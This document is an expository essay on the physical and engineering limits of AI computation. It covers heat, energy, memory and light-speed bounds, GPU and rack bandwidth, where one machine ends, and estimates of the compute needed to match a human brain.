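# Physical and architectural limits on AI computation: single machines and distributed systems

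## What is being limited, and where one machine ends

Every operation a computer performs takes time, energy and space, and every signal between its parts takes time to arrive. These facts, along with the way engineers build and connect machines, limit AI computation. The subject draws on physics, chip design and the study of distributed systems, which are groups of processors that work on a common task by exchanging messages. It also involves philosophy, because setting a meaningful limit on what an agent can compute requires specifying which hardware belongs to the agent.

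A short argument leads from such limits to a ceiling on intelligence:

1. Thinking is computation.
2. An agent's computation runs on the agent's own hardware.
3. That hardware is one machine, of finite size, speed and energy supply.
4. So the limits of that machine are limits on the agent's ability.

The claim that thinking is computation is usually an assumption. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of how large and fast a computing object could be, repeats the view that everything intelligent beings do, including art and emotion, can count as information processing. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, says that for a materialist, a system computationally identical to the neural connections of a human brain would have identical cognitive abilities. Takahashi leaves open how much of human versatility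 comes from the body and its surroundings.

Whether the computation runs on the agent's own hardware depends on how one counts the work that the agent requests from other programs, rented machines and people. To assess the claim about one finite machine, we need to know what limits heat, energy and signal speed impose, and how far present chips are from those limits. Whether the hardware counts as one machine depends on how well work divides among processors, and the evidence for this comes from training clusters, distant data centres and teams of model copies. The conclusion also requires a view of how ability grows with computation, on which estimates of AI capability differ a good deal.

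### Three bounds

The term "computing power" covers at least three quantities, each with its own limit: the total number of operations per second, the speed of one chain of dependent steps, and the amount of information that can affect a single step.

Engineers measure the total in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. NVIDIA's H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that does most AI work. It can do about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. At that rate, a job of a trillion FLOP takes about a millisecond.

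Adding processors increases a system's total operations per second, but it does not speed up a chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A processor that does one operation per nanosecond takes 1,000 seconds to add a trillion separate pairs of numbers. A thousand such processors take one second, because no addition needs the result of another. A different job is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeat this on each remainder for a trillion rounds. If each round counts as one operation, one processor takes 1,000 seconds. A thousand processors take just as long, because only one round can run at a time and the other 999 processors are idle. Computer scientists call the length of such a chain its serial depth.

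Real chips show the same split in milder form. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has about 3.5 times the low-precision arithmetic throughput of its predecessor, Blackwell. The gain is the product of having 224 parallel processing blocks instead of 160, arithmetic units twice as wide, and a clock 25% faster. Only the faster clock shortens a chain of dependent steps, and only if each step still takes the same number of clock cycles.

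The least familiar bound is on the information available to each step. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives a precise way to state it. An event *a* "happened before" an event *b* if *a* came earlier in the same process, if *a* was the sending of a message and *b* its receipt, or if a series of such links leads from *a* to *b*. Only events that happened before *b* can affect it. So a step can depend only on information that has reached its location in time, however much more the system holds elsewhere.

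The time a chip takes to read all of its memory depends on the memory's capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is the amount of data the chip can hold close by, and bandwidth is the amount of data a memory or a link can move per second. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes 15 milliseconds. If every step of a computation had to read everything in memory, the chip could manage at most about 67 steps per second, although its clock ticks more than two billion times per second.

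Communication is limited by latency as well as bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message is. Sandberg cites the network engineer David Clark's point that money can fix bandwidth problems, but the speed of light limits how far latency can be reduced. Adding a second fibre next to the first doubles the bandwidth but doesn't change the latency.

### What an AI model does with the hardware

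Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A model consists of layers that run in a fixed order, each processing the output of the one before. The layers mainly multiply their input by large tables of numbers called weights.

Training sets the weights. The system runs a large quantity of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The text already exists, so the processors can work on millions of tokens at once between updates. The updates have to happen in order, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. Inference, which means running a trained model, produces new text without changing the weights, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. A 10,000-token answer from a 100-layer model therefore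 takes a million layer computations, one after another.

NVIDIA divides the demand for computation into pre-training, post-training and long reasoning. A model acquires its general knowledge in pre-training, and post-training refines its behaviour through further examples and reinforcement. In long reasoning, the model generates extra tokens before answering. Pre-training requires an enormous amount of computation in total but tolerates delay, while long reasoning is limited by how quickly the model can generate tokens one after another.

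A small calculation shows why the peak FLOP/s of a chip can mislead. *How To Scale Your Model* works with two times:

- arithmetic time = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP/s of the chip
- transfer time = bytes to move ÷ bandwidth in bytes per second

If the chip can compute and move data simultaneously, the job takes about as long as the slower of the two; if it can't, the job takes the sum of both times. When an H100 processes a single token, it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or one FLOP per byte. But it can do roughly 300 FLOP in the time it needs to read one byte from its memory, so its arithmetic units are busy only about one three-hundredth of the time. *What is your GPU*, from the Belgian research institute imec, gives a similar ratio, about 280, for NVIDIA's newer B200.

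The remedy is to process several hundred tokens together, from different users or different parts of a text, so that each weight read from memory is used for all of them. Throughput, the total work the system completes per second across all tasks, then rises about three-hundredfold, but no single user gets an answer sooner. Utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job uses, also rises, although H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of the advertised peak, according to the textbook.

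### What counts as a single machine

Lamport's paper also contains a test for where one machine stops. A system is distributed, he wrote, if the delay of its messages is not negligible compared to the time between events in a single process. He added that even one computer can count as a distributed system, with its control unit, memory and input channels as separate processes. Sandberg turned much the same idea into a number:

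*S* = length of the system ÷ (signal speed × time of one step)

*S* is the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. The parts can behave as a unit when *S* is far below 1, but when it is far above 1, each part has to do a lot of work before it receives a signal from the others.

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so *S* is roughly 1. By Lamport's test the brain is already a distributed system, though hardly anyone considers it several machines. Sandberg explains this by modularity, with small local systems handling most processing quickly and slower brain-wide systems stepping in when needed. He estimated that a mind that acts as a whole only about every hundred milliseconds, as a human mind does, could span 30,000 kilometres before light delay forced it to slow down.

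A notebook extends a person's memory without obvious limit, but finding the right page takes seconds and reading brings in only a few words per second. Some philosophers hold that the notebook can be part of its owner's mind (the extended mind thesis). In hardware terms, it is a memory with large capacity but very high latency and very low bandwidth. This slowness hardly matters in long division, where each step takes several seconds anyway, but it makes the notebook useless for recognising a face.

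The GPU looks like the clearest case of one machine, though it has many internal parts. Rubin has 224 processing blocks spread over two dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside one package. *How to Think About GPUs*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, describes groups of 32 arithmetic cores that all execute the same instruction in each cycle, so the thousands of cores do not act as independent computers. There are delays within a GPU too, and SemiAnalysis notes that memory cells respond in tens of nanoseconds while transistors switch in less than one. The count of GPUs is also a convention, which can change while the amount of hardware stays the same. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* recounts that NVIDIA first named its Rubin rack NVL144, after the number of dies, and then went back to NVL72, after the number of packages.

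Manufacturers have stretched the idea of one machine to cover a whole rack. NVIDIA says that the 72 linked GPUs of its earlier GB200 rack act "as a single, massive GPU", though the rack contains two miles of cable, according to DCD's *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs*. The description has some basis in engineering, because the GPUs' connections to each other are much faster than their connections outside the rack. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, while its network card to the outside carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, which is one-eighteenth as much. Engineers call a group of processors that share the fastest available links a node; it used to be one server and is now often a rack. A cluster is many nodes connected by a slower network to work on one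 job. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) makes the same distinction between a "scale-up domain" and the "scale-out network" around it.

The Rubin rack's specifications allow a finer measurement. The table gives the time one GPU would need, at peak rates, to take in 288 gigabytes, the capacity of its own memory. For the links, it uses half of NVIDIA's figures because the company adds the two directions of traffic together, as SemiAnalysis points out.

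| Where the data sits | Bandwidth into one GPU | Time for 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own memory | 19.2 TB/s | 0.015 s |
| Other GPUs in the same rack | 1.5 TB/s | 0.19 s |
| Outside the rack | 0.225 TB/s | 1.3 s |

Bandwidth falls about thirteenfold at the edge of the GPU and about sevenfold at the edge of the rack. In the previous generation, the GB200, it fell roughly ninefold at the GPU and eighteenfold at the rack. So if the sharpest drop in bandwidth marks the end of a machine, the machine ended at the rack in one generation and at the chip in the next. It seems better to say that bandwidth declines from the chip outward, with sharper drops at points that engineers can move.

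Where one machine ends is also a matter of degree within a data centre. Barroso (2009), in *The Datacenter as a Computer*, argued that the large sites of internet companies were more than collections of servers under one roof, because much of their hardware and software had to work together. NVIDIA now calls the data centre "the unit of compute" and describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs in more than 550 racks. Reaching memory in another server still takes longer than reaching local memory. Lecture slides from the University of Utah, from about 2012, give access times of 0.1 microseconds for a server's own memory and 300 microseconds for memory elsewhere in the data centre. RAMCloud (2015), a storage system for low-latency data centres, reduced remote access to between 5 and 10 microseconds. These figures come from different systems and are not a controlled comparison, but they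 suggest how much better networking can reduce delays between servers.

That kind of help does not work for two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message and its reply need at least 10 milliseconds. A chain of steps that alternates between the sites therefore loses more than 20 million clock cycles on every exchange. If each site instead works alone for ten seconds before swapping results, the delay is one part in a thousand, which is negligible by Lamport's test (whether the link can carry the results fast enough depends on bandwidth). Lamport left it to the application whether one event is a single machine instruction or the run of a whole subprogram. This choice strongly affects Sandberg's *S*. He put *S* for the Internet at around 3, barely above the brain's, which follows from a length of 1,000 kilometres and a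 step of about a millisecond. With a step of one nanosecond, *S* for the same network is about 3 million.

Delay cannot determine whether a rented server is part of the same machine as the model that calls it. The server may stand in the same building as the GPUs that run the model, much closer to them than the two halves of a two-site cluster are to each other. It is separate because its owner controls it and can raise the price, refuse the job or return a wrong result. Takahashi similarly defines an agent's boundary by the arrangement of the sensors and actuators under its control, and treats distance as a separate limit on how fast the agent can respond. Control comes in degrees and is not the same as ownership. Many models run on GPUs that their developers lease from a cloud company, and if ownership were the test, those models would have no hardware of their own.

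## What physics allows a single machine to do

However one draws an agent's boundary, the hardware inside it is made of matter and runs on energy, so four physical limits apply to it. Landauer's bound sets the minimum heat released by erasing information. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits a machine's speed based on its energy, the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can hold, and the speed of light sets the minimum delay between two places. These limits don't depend on transistors or any other technology, so they also apply to machines that nobody yet knows how to build. An "operation" here usually means a change to one bit. A FLOP involves many such changes, so a limit on operations per second is not directly a limit on FLOP/s.

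### Heat from erasing information

Landauer's bound is:

- heat per erased bit ≥ *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The basic laws of physics never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere else. It can survive in another register, in which case the machine has only moved the bit, or it can pass into the random motion of molecules as heat. John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must produce heat, but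 Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must. NOT loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. AND loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, and those three can't be told apart from the output alone.

Takahashi estimates that a floating-point operation (FLOP) on *N*-bit numbers loses between *N* and *N* log *N* bits. For 16-bit numbers, that is 16 to 64 bits, so one FLOP must produce at least roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat at room temperature. Present chips produce far more, but the bound would matter a good deal for denser and faster ones. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, each switching 10¹⁵ times per second. If each switch erased a bit, a cubic centimetre would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

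A machine can avoid most of this energy loss by not erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible operations. A reversible computer keeps enough of its intermediate results to run backwards from output to input. Its logic gates can then take energy from a battery and return it after each operation. The intermediate results take up memory, but the machine can undo them and reuse the space. According to Sandberg, the memory needed grows only slowly with the length of the computation.

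Even a reversible computer must release some heat when it corrects errors, because correction turns several wrong states into the same right one and so can't be reversed. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that if each step goes wrong with a small probability *ε*, it adds about *ε* log(1/*ε*) bits of disorder, which the machine has to expel, releasing Landauer's minimum heat for each bit. With one error in 10¹⁵ steps, this comes to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per step, or twenty trillion times less heat than erasing a bit at every step. However low the error rate, the total heat still grows in proportion to the number of steps. A machine that takes in data from an unpredictable world also can't always undo what it has recorded, so it must eventually erase data, which releases more heat, or find more memory. Reversible computing doesn't change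 the limits on speed, memory and signal delay.

### Energy and speed

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit on how fast anything can change:

- time to reach a distinguishable state ≥ *h* ÷ 4*E*

Here *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. The proof assumes an isolated system. "Distinguishable" means that a measurement could tell the new state from the old one with certainty. In quantum mechanics, such states are called orthogonal. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, note that the limit also covers systems with several parts, including entangled ones. A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach 4*E*/*h* changes per second. One that runs through a long series of different states can reach half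 that rate, about 3 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule.

If each operation produces a distinguishable state, the bound limits how many operations per second a machine can perform with a given amount of energy, regardless of its design. Lloyd points out that dividing the energy among a thousand gates makes each gate a thousand times slower, so the total rate stays the same.

Physicists have long been suspicious of such arguments. Sandberg quotes Landauer on people who derive speed limits from a one-line formula: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." The Margolus–Levitin theorem is sound, but the step from changes of state to operations is contested. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum systems that can compute arbitrarily fast relative to their energy.

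Jordan's design is a quantum computer with an internal clock, a row of bits that records how many operations the machine has completed. The clock starts in a quantum combination of many readings, which travels along the row like a long wave. Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program so that, apart from a small chance of error, the whole wave starts before the first operation and ends beyond the last. The machine then passes through only about three distinguishable states (before, during and after the program), however long the program is. It obeys the theorem, yet the ratio of its speed to its energy grows without limit as the program gets longer.

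Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, but he concludes that energy alone does not set the limit. The limit also depends on assuming a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed, so that two neighbouring bits can't interact faster than a signal crosses the gap between them. He leaves open whether his design could survive noise. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports both his objection and Lloyd's argument, while Reilly and Lloyd still treat the energy bound as a cap on operations. It seems safe to apply the bound to conventional computers, where every logic gate produces a distinguishable state, and to treat it as provisional for quantum computers.

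### Memory and delay

The Bekenstein bound limits the information *I*, in bits, inside a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*:

- *I* ≤ 2π*ER* ÷ (*ħc* ln 2)

Here *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is *h* divided by 2π. The bound applies to an isolated region and counts all of its energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass. Such a region has a finite range of possible states, and quantum uncertainty limits how finely that range can be divided into distinguishable states, so the number of usable states is finite. The limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. Sandberg calculates that a proton can hold at most 44 bits and a hydrogen atom about four million.

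The bound is very loose for ordinary objects. A one-kilogram, one-litre sphere could hold up to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits by this formula, but a calculation based on the particles that could fill the litre gives a figure almost a hundred billion times lower.

The speed of light sets a limit that needs no comparable caveats. A signal takes at least *d*/*c* to cross a distance *d*, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. The table gives the time for one crossing at that speed and the number of one-nanosecond steps a processor completes in that time.

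| Object | Distance | Crossing time | One-nanosecond steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 centimetres | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.1 |
| Building | 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1,000 |
| Continent | 4,500 kilometres | 15 milliseconds | 15 million |
| Earth, straight through | 12,700 kilometres | 42 milliseconds | 42 million |

These are minimum times. Signals take 50% longer in glass fibre, and equipment along the route adds further delay. Delay grows in proportion to a machine's length, while the space for processors and memory grows with the cube of the length. A machine ten times as long can therefore hold a thousand times as much hardware, but signals take ten times as long to cross it.

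### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its energy is its whole mass converted by Einstein's formula:

- *E* = *mc*² = 1 kg × (3.00 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules
- operations per second ≤ 4*E*/*h* ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

This figure uses the rate for simple flips. It would be half as large for operations that cycle through many states, but a factor of two hardly matters at this scale.

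Lloyd estimated the memory by counting the states the energy could occupy if it filled the litre as radiation. The base-2 logarithm of that count gives 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. The estimate includes only photons, but adding other kinds of particle would change it little, since even ten thousand times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold.

If the laptop uses all its memory, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or once every 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Light takes about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the ten-centimetre machine, which is around 10¹⁰ times the flip time. This ratio is Sandberg's *S*. During one flip, light travels about a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom.

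So a bit can flip ten billion times before a change on the far side of the laptop can affect it. A computation in which every step needed data from across the machine would run ten billion times more slowly than the bits can flip. The laptop can reach its full rate only on work that splits into a vast number of local computations, which is why Lloyd describes it as highly parallel. By Lamport's test, it is a distributed system. Its *S* is about 200 times that of an Earth-sized computer with one-nanosecond steps. Faster parts shrink the region that can work in step, so making a computer compact does not make it one processor. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond but only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond.

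A designer could make the laptop more serial by concentrating its energy in fewer bits, which would then flip faster, but this would leave much of the memory unused. Even an ideal machine therefore cannot reach its maximum serial speed and use its maximum memory at the same time.

Heat makes the full speed implausible, and Lloyd concludes that the laptop would have to run slower. Its memory would be radiation at 587 million kelvin, which he says would look like a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to expel its errors through its surface, and he finds that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, the power flowing through it would be 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

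Lloyd also considered a version made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Flipping faster would start to break the molecules apart, according to Sandberg, because the energy of each change would exceed the energy of chemical bonds. If the machine were ten centimetres across, its *S* would be about 300,000, so it would still be a distributed system by a wide margin. Reading even a hundredth of its memory, 10²³ bits, through a single channel that carries a trillion bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

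### The black-hole case

Shrinking a computer reduces the crossing time. A kilogram can shrink no further than a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, where it becomes a black hole. Its energy is unchanged, so by Lloyd's calculation it can still do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory falls to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 4.8 petabytes, which is exactly what the Bekenstein bound allows for that mass and radius. Because the energy is spread over so few bits, each flips once every 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and a signal can travel around the hole in about a fifth of that time. Every bit can therefore affect every other bit within a single operation, so the computation is fully serial.

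A one-kilogram black hole, which works as a single processor, therefore has about 10¹⁵ times less memory than the litre-sized laptop. According to *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, it would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. Lloyd says that no known technology could compress matter this far, and whether a black hole can compute at all depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists do not yet have. The case is useful mainly as the limit of a trade-off between memory and serial operation, since anything less dense than a black hole has to do some of its work in parallel.

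### Planet-sized computers

Sandberg's survey considers computers as large as planets or larger, which he calls "Jupiter brains". Gravity is one constraint on their size. A solid ball of diamond more than about 9,760 kilometres in radius would crush its own centre. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the possible mass, so the machine gains computing power, but signals take twice as long to cross it.

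Heat is often a tighter constraint. A ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface. Sandberg's formula for the largest radius is:

- *r* = 3*σT*⁴ ÷ *P*

*T* is the highest temperature the material can stand, *P* is the heat produced per cubic metre, and *σ* is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units). For a material that survives 1,000 kelvin and produces one watt per cubic metre, the largest radius is 170 kilometres. Sandberg acknowledges that a bare sphere is the worst shape for cooling. Large external radiators would help, but would also spread the machine out.

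His worked example, named Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors are cubes 0.3 millimetres wide, small enough for light to cross in one picosecond step, and each has about 100 links to others. Only 1% of the links are long, but they fill about 2,200 times the volume of the processors. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and wiring takes up nearly all of the interior. The ratio of wiring to processors rises with size, because the number of long links grows with the volume and each link must be longer.

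At 4 kelvin Zeus can radiate only ten billion watts into space, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. Its dimensions imply about 5 × 10²⁸ processors (Sandberg's own count, 5 × 10³⁷, does not fit the volumes he gives). At one operation per picosecond each, they would do 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second, so the machine could erase only one bit per 200 million operations, and nearly all of its work would have to be reversible. Messages between distant processors would take about 40 billion steps.

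Sandberg's larger example, Uranos, is a swarm of separate structures around the Sun at the Earth's distance. It collects 3 × 10²⁵ watts and has far more area for cooling than Zeus, so it can erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second, about 3 × 10¹³ times as many. But a message between its parts takes 11 minutes on average. He suggests combining the two designs, with cold machines like Zeus storing information and the swarm processing it.

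Takahashi suggests that an agent acting in the world could try to get around such delays by stationing copies of itself near distant events and letting them act on predictions, but the delay returns if the copies have to agree before acting. Distant hardware adds to the agent's total computation without adding much to what it can do within a short deadline.

### Operations and results

All of these bounds limit the number, speed and reach of a machine's operations, but what the operations achieve also depends on the program. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion one at a time needs about a trillion additions, while one that uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs three operations. Sandberg sets aside what he calls "software limits", such as the difficulty of a problem, the ability to write correct programs and the ability to obtain information, but he remarks that they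 may turn out to be harder barriers than physics.

Enormous hardware can be less useful than its operation count suggests. Takahashi points out that the computation needed for many problems grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a program has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, at one operation per combination. A computer that does 10¹⁵ operations per second can try all the combinations of about 50 choices in one second. The ultimate laptop, which is more than 10³⁵ times as fast, could try all the combinations of 168 choices in the same time.

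## How far brains and present chips are from the limits

A person is the usual example of an agent that thinks with one machine. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, its signals are slow compared with those in electronics, and the skull fixes its size. People can't add memory to a brain or wire one brain directly to another, so they have to pass on what they know through slow channels such as speech and writing.

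AI hardware has none of these restrictions in the same form. Many arguments about the limits of AI still start from the brain, because it is the only working example of human-level intelligence. These arguments depend on how much computation the brain does and how close it is to the physical limits, and researchers' estimates of both differ by large factors.

### How much computation it takes to match a brain

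In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He likened the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting the existing bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but the new bridge might need far fewer.

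| Method | Estimate in FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic: count the signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Nobody can reliably measure what a neuron computes during live behaviour |
| Functional: scale up from the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ | The retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain |
| Functional: scale up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Two of the main inputs are guesses |
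| Limit: divide the brain's power by Landauer's bound | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP |
| Communication: compare the brain's internal traffic with a computer's | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith did not check these estimates |

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. He thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which adds up to the same range across the brain. He assumes that this range also covers learning, and that the brain's other forms of signalling add little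 because most are slower, rarer or less precise. Using one very detailed model of a neuron would raise the total to about 10²¹ FLOP/s, while redundancy among neurons could bring it below 10¹³.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scales up the computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina also does other work, and neural networks that predict its output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

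Carlsmith bases his visual cortex estimate on an image classifier that uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures per second, roughly the human rate. His middle case assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need a hundred times more, and that this work occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls his figures for both assumptions "very made-up".

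The communication method has produced two quite different estimates of the brain's computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, judged that the brain moves information no better than NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross per second. Supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such crossing per second, so AI Impacts multiplied its estimate by that ratio and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

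Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He stresses that the neuroscience is far from settled.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. This is mainly because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run the neurons' algorithm, just as a laptop would waste most of its computation if it multiplied two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to emulate a 3-megahertz Super Nintendo perfectly, although less exact emulators had run most games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. The essay lowers its estimate by a factor of about 100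 for this reason, but acknowledges that it doesn't justify that number.

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a single chip may already have enough arithmetic to match a brain, but it may not have enough memory. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that each synapse stores about five bits. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 63 terabytes, enough to fill about 220 Rubin GPUs. *Thoughts on hardware* estimates that the brain's learned information, once compressed, is at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. Carlsmith deliberately left memory and bandwidth out of his estimates, and he warns that they therefore can't show which actual computers could match a brain.

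### What 20 watts can pay for

At room temperature, Landauer's bound allows 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per second for each watt, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ per second. At body temperature, this limit is about 3% lower. Converting it to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. Carlsmith gets about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ with present designs for digital multipliers, which erase many more bits in intermediate steps.

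The result is an upper limit on how much information the brain can erase, and the true amount is probably far lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), notes from one of Carlsmith's interviews, Wolpert expects the method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length. Similarly, the physicist Jess Riedel says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that the nerves carrying a simple command, such as to kick a leg, use far more energy than its bits require.

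The bound also does not strictly limit the FLOP/s that a computer would need to match the brain. A reversible process can do a lot of computation while erasing very little, and if the brain worked that way, an ordinary computer might need more FLOP/s than the bound suggests. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, mostly because several experts thought so and because the other methods give lower estimates.

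The bound also gives a rough measure of the brain's efficiency. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and each FLOP erases eight bits, Landauer's minimum is 23 microwatts. The brain uses nearly a million times as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has claimed that the brain falls short of the thermodynamic limit by about the same factor, and Cannell has argued at length that he is wrong.

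### Whether the brain is near its limit

Cannell begins by arguing that thermal noise, the random motion caused by heat, can flip a switch that uses only Landauer's minimum energy. At room temperature that minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and a switch using so little gives the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about once in a hundred operations. A reliable switch needs around 1 electronvolt, about 50 times Landauer's minimum.

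Wires take up most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell counts one unit of switching energy for each nanometre that a bit travels, because an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt spreads over about a nanometre. By this measure, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. The synapses need about the same again, since he treats each one as an analog multiplier that must move about 100,000 charged particles for 8 bits of precision. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

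Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Power rises in proportion to speed, so if a device with the brain's circuits and efficiency used 10 watts at a thousand steps per second, it would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. A machine limited to 10 watts can have a large memory that it reads slowly or a small one that it reads fast, and Cannell thinks a learning machine does better with the large memory. He also argues that the need for cooling prevents the brain from being much smaller. If it shrank tenfold in length at the same power and lost heat only by radiation, its surface would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

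*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes Cannell's physics. Storing a bit reliably takes more energy than Landauer's 0.02 electronvolts, but a machine can in principle recover all but that 0.02 when it erases the bit. Multiplication can also be done digitally, and by Landauer's bound a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

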